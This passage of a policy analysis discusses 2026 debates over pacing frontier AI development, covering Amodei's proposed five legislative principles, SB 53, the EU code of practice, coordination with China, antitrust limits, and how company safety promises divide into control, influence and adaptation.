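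Other critics doubt that a company under commercial pressure can lead such a race. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns conflict with his financial interests, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf objects that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Some sceptics also see Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

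Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to do what it thought was right. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes has, but not always. Amodei also accepts much of Karpf's point. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation" as a complete solution, because one company's defection is enough to endanger the public.

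The record suggests that the race to the top works fairly well for practices that require little sacrifice or help with recruitment. There is much less evidence that it works for practices that require a large sacrifice, and the best candidate for an example is OpenAI's training delay. The evidence would be stronger if competitors also adopted a waiting period, or lengthened their delays after Anthropic lengthened its own.

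### From company policy to law

The frameworks have affected careless companies most clearly through legislation, because a law can bind a developer that does not care about its reputation for safety. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

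The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

Both texts turn parts of the companies' own practice into public rules, which supports Amodei's account. But under both, each developer still decides for itself much of what counts as acceptable risk. Under SB 53, a company can be penalized for breaking a promise in its framework, so it has a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate compliance documents, which may let their voluntary policies stay more ambitious. A fine of $1 million would hardly deter a company from releasing a model that could earn it billions, although the bad publicity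 might.

### Proposals to slow the whole industry

Until 2026, companies mostly asked governments for transparency and testing. Many of the people who build the models now want a way to control the pace of development. In the summer of 2026, staff at leading AI companies and others signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort. According to a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, the effort would create the technology and rules for controlling how fast automated AI development advances.

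The letter calls for the ability to slow down later, not for a pause now. Dean Ball, who signed it, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace of progress still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who also signed, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. He would use the extra time for better interpretability, independent auditing, alignment research and stronger ways to control models, among other things.

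In a letter to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded an immediate pause. Sanders quoted earlier promises by all three companies to stop in certain circumstances, according to the text reprinted by Mowshowitz. Anthropic had already dropped its promise. The letter shows that a voluntary pledge can be used politically even after the company has dropped it.

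In September, Amodei joined the calls to slow down. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own.

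Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, endorsed the plan within hours, but that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented and Washington called it a hoax. In *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Kanchwala reports that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation.

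#### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or an organisation that it licensed, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
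- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to give outsiders roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit.** For 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future models. An agency could lengthen this period substantially.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry, for instance by blocking models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

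In Armstrong's model, such a law would set a minimum level of safety for every team, so none could win by going below it. This would remove much of Anthropic's reason for caution about acting alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. The difference roughly measures how much longer Amodei thinks the company can wait when its competitors have to wait too.

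*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's response, estimates that even a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by only about two months. It would postpone the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they generously assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

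Lifland supports the first three principles and likes the waiting period, but would make it longer. He would also rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that lack a good safety argument. A limit on computing power depends less on tests that nobody yet trusts. Regulators assessing safety arguments would have to make disputed judgements about each model, which Lifland currently sees no way to avoid. He still thinks governments should have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust the companies.

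Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

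#### China

A purely American law could slow American companies while Chinese developers caught up. Amodei proposes combining such a law with tighter export controls on chips, blocks on remote access to data centres, and better protection against theft and copying. He thinks America's lead is long enough to allow reasonable precautions.

Lifland, unlike Amodei, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks the two countries would need an agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes how such an agreement might work. Domestic law and export controls might be enough if Amodei is right that safety needs only a year or two, but they would leave most of the danger in place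 if Lifland is right.

As a first step, the White House announced an incident-reporting hotline with China in September 2026, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help after an accident, but it does not limit what either country builds. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an American document, advocates embedded evaluators across the industry. That could help with verification later, since neither country will accept limits it cannot check.

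An agreement would also make some safeguards cheaper. Anthropic recommends security strong enough to resist the most capable attackers who are not part of a credible safety regime. Countries and companies inside the regime would not have to guard their model weights against each other. Until there is an agreement, each developer has to plan for theft by some of the world's best-funded spy agencies.

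#### Antitrust law

Competing companies cannot simply agree to slow down. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and a promise by rivals to delay their products looks much like a cartel's promise to limit supply. Each company can decide independently to pause, and it can publish its safety methods, which others may copy. The legal danger grows when companies agree on release dates, computing power or how capable their models may become.

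There is a good reason for this rule, since a few leading companies could use a safety agreement to protect their position or keep smaller competitors out. But it also prohibits, or at least discourages, the kind of mutual pause that Hassabis and Amodei said they would prefer. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

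Hammond proposes an industry group with narrow exemptions from antitrust law. The group would share safety practices, pay for independent testing, report incidents and enforce coordinated delays. He would base it on section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which allows the US government to approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Government approval would partly address the concern about cartels, because officials could reject terms that mainly helped the companies. It would also make the group depend on an administration that has so far resisted regulation.

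| Step | What one company can do | What needs a government |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Admit them | Making every developer admit them |
| Waiting period before a model helps build its successors | Adopt one for itself | Applying it to competitors |
| Blocking an unsafe model | Hold back its own | Stopping anyone else's |
| Coordinated slowdown | Announce its own pause | Protection from antitrust law |
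| Controls on chips | Argue for them | Passing and enforcing them |
| Agreement with China | Develop ways to check compliance | Everything else |

### Control, influence and adaptation

Planners often separate what they control, what they can influence and what they must adapt to. The agency that runs the Thames Barrier controls the gates, can influence how local authorities use the land nearby, and has to adapt to the rising sea. AI companies' safety targets fall into the same three groups, though some belong partly to two of them.

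| Target or promise | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: keep its weapons filters at least as strong as now | Control | Its own staff build them, although attackers will adapt |
| Google DeepMind: approve a safety case before releasing a model at a threshold | Control | It can wait until the case is good enough |
| Microsoft: pause if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk | Control | It decides whether to continue |
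| OpenAI: build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Control and adaptation | It controls the effort, but not how hard the problem is |
| Anthropic: keep catastrophic risk from the whole industry low | Influence | Its competitors and governments have to act |
| OpenAI: shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes | Influence | Other developers have to accept the limits |
| OpenAI: ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Influence | Other companies, voters and governments also shape the result |
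| Anthropic: delay if it has a clear lead in automated research | Adaptation | The condition depends on how fast competitors advance |

What outsiders should expect from a company depends on whether it controls something, can only influence it, or must adapt to it. A company can make firm promises about what it controls, and it alone is to blame if it breaks them. For what it can only influence, it can report what it tried and whether anyone changed what they were doing. Anthropic's three policy goals measure whether it publishes proposals, which it controls, but not whether any government adopts them. For what a company must adapt to, it can publish the signs it is watching for and what it will do when they appear. For example, an AI company might say how it will change its safeguards once an open-weight model reaches a given level of ability.

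A company may be tempted to treat something it controls as dependent on others. At the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry be secure against the best state-backed attackers, which one company may well be unable to achieve without government help. But it also recommends restrictions strong enough to stop a developer's own employees, including its chief executive, from misusing its models. Anthropic does not need a competitor's cooperation to limit what its own chief executive can do. It plans to monitor insiders, but it lists restrictions this strong only among its recommendations for the industry.
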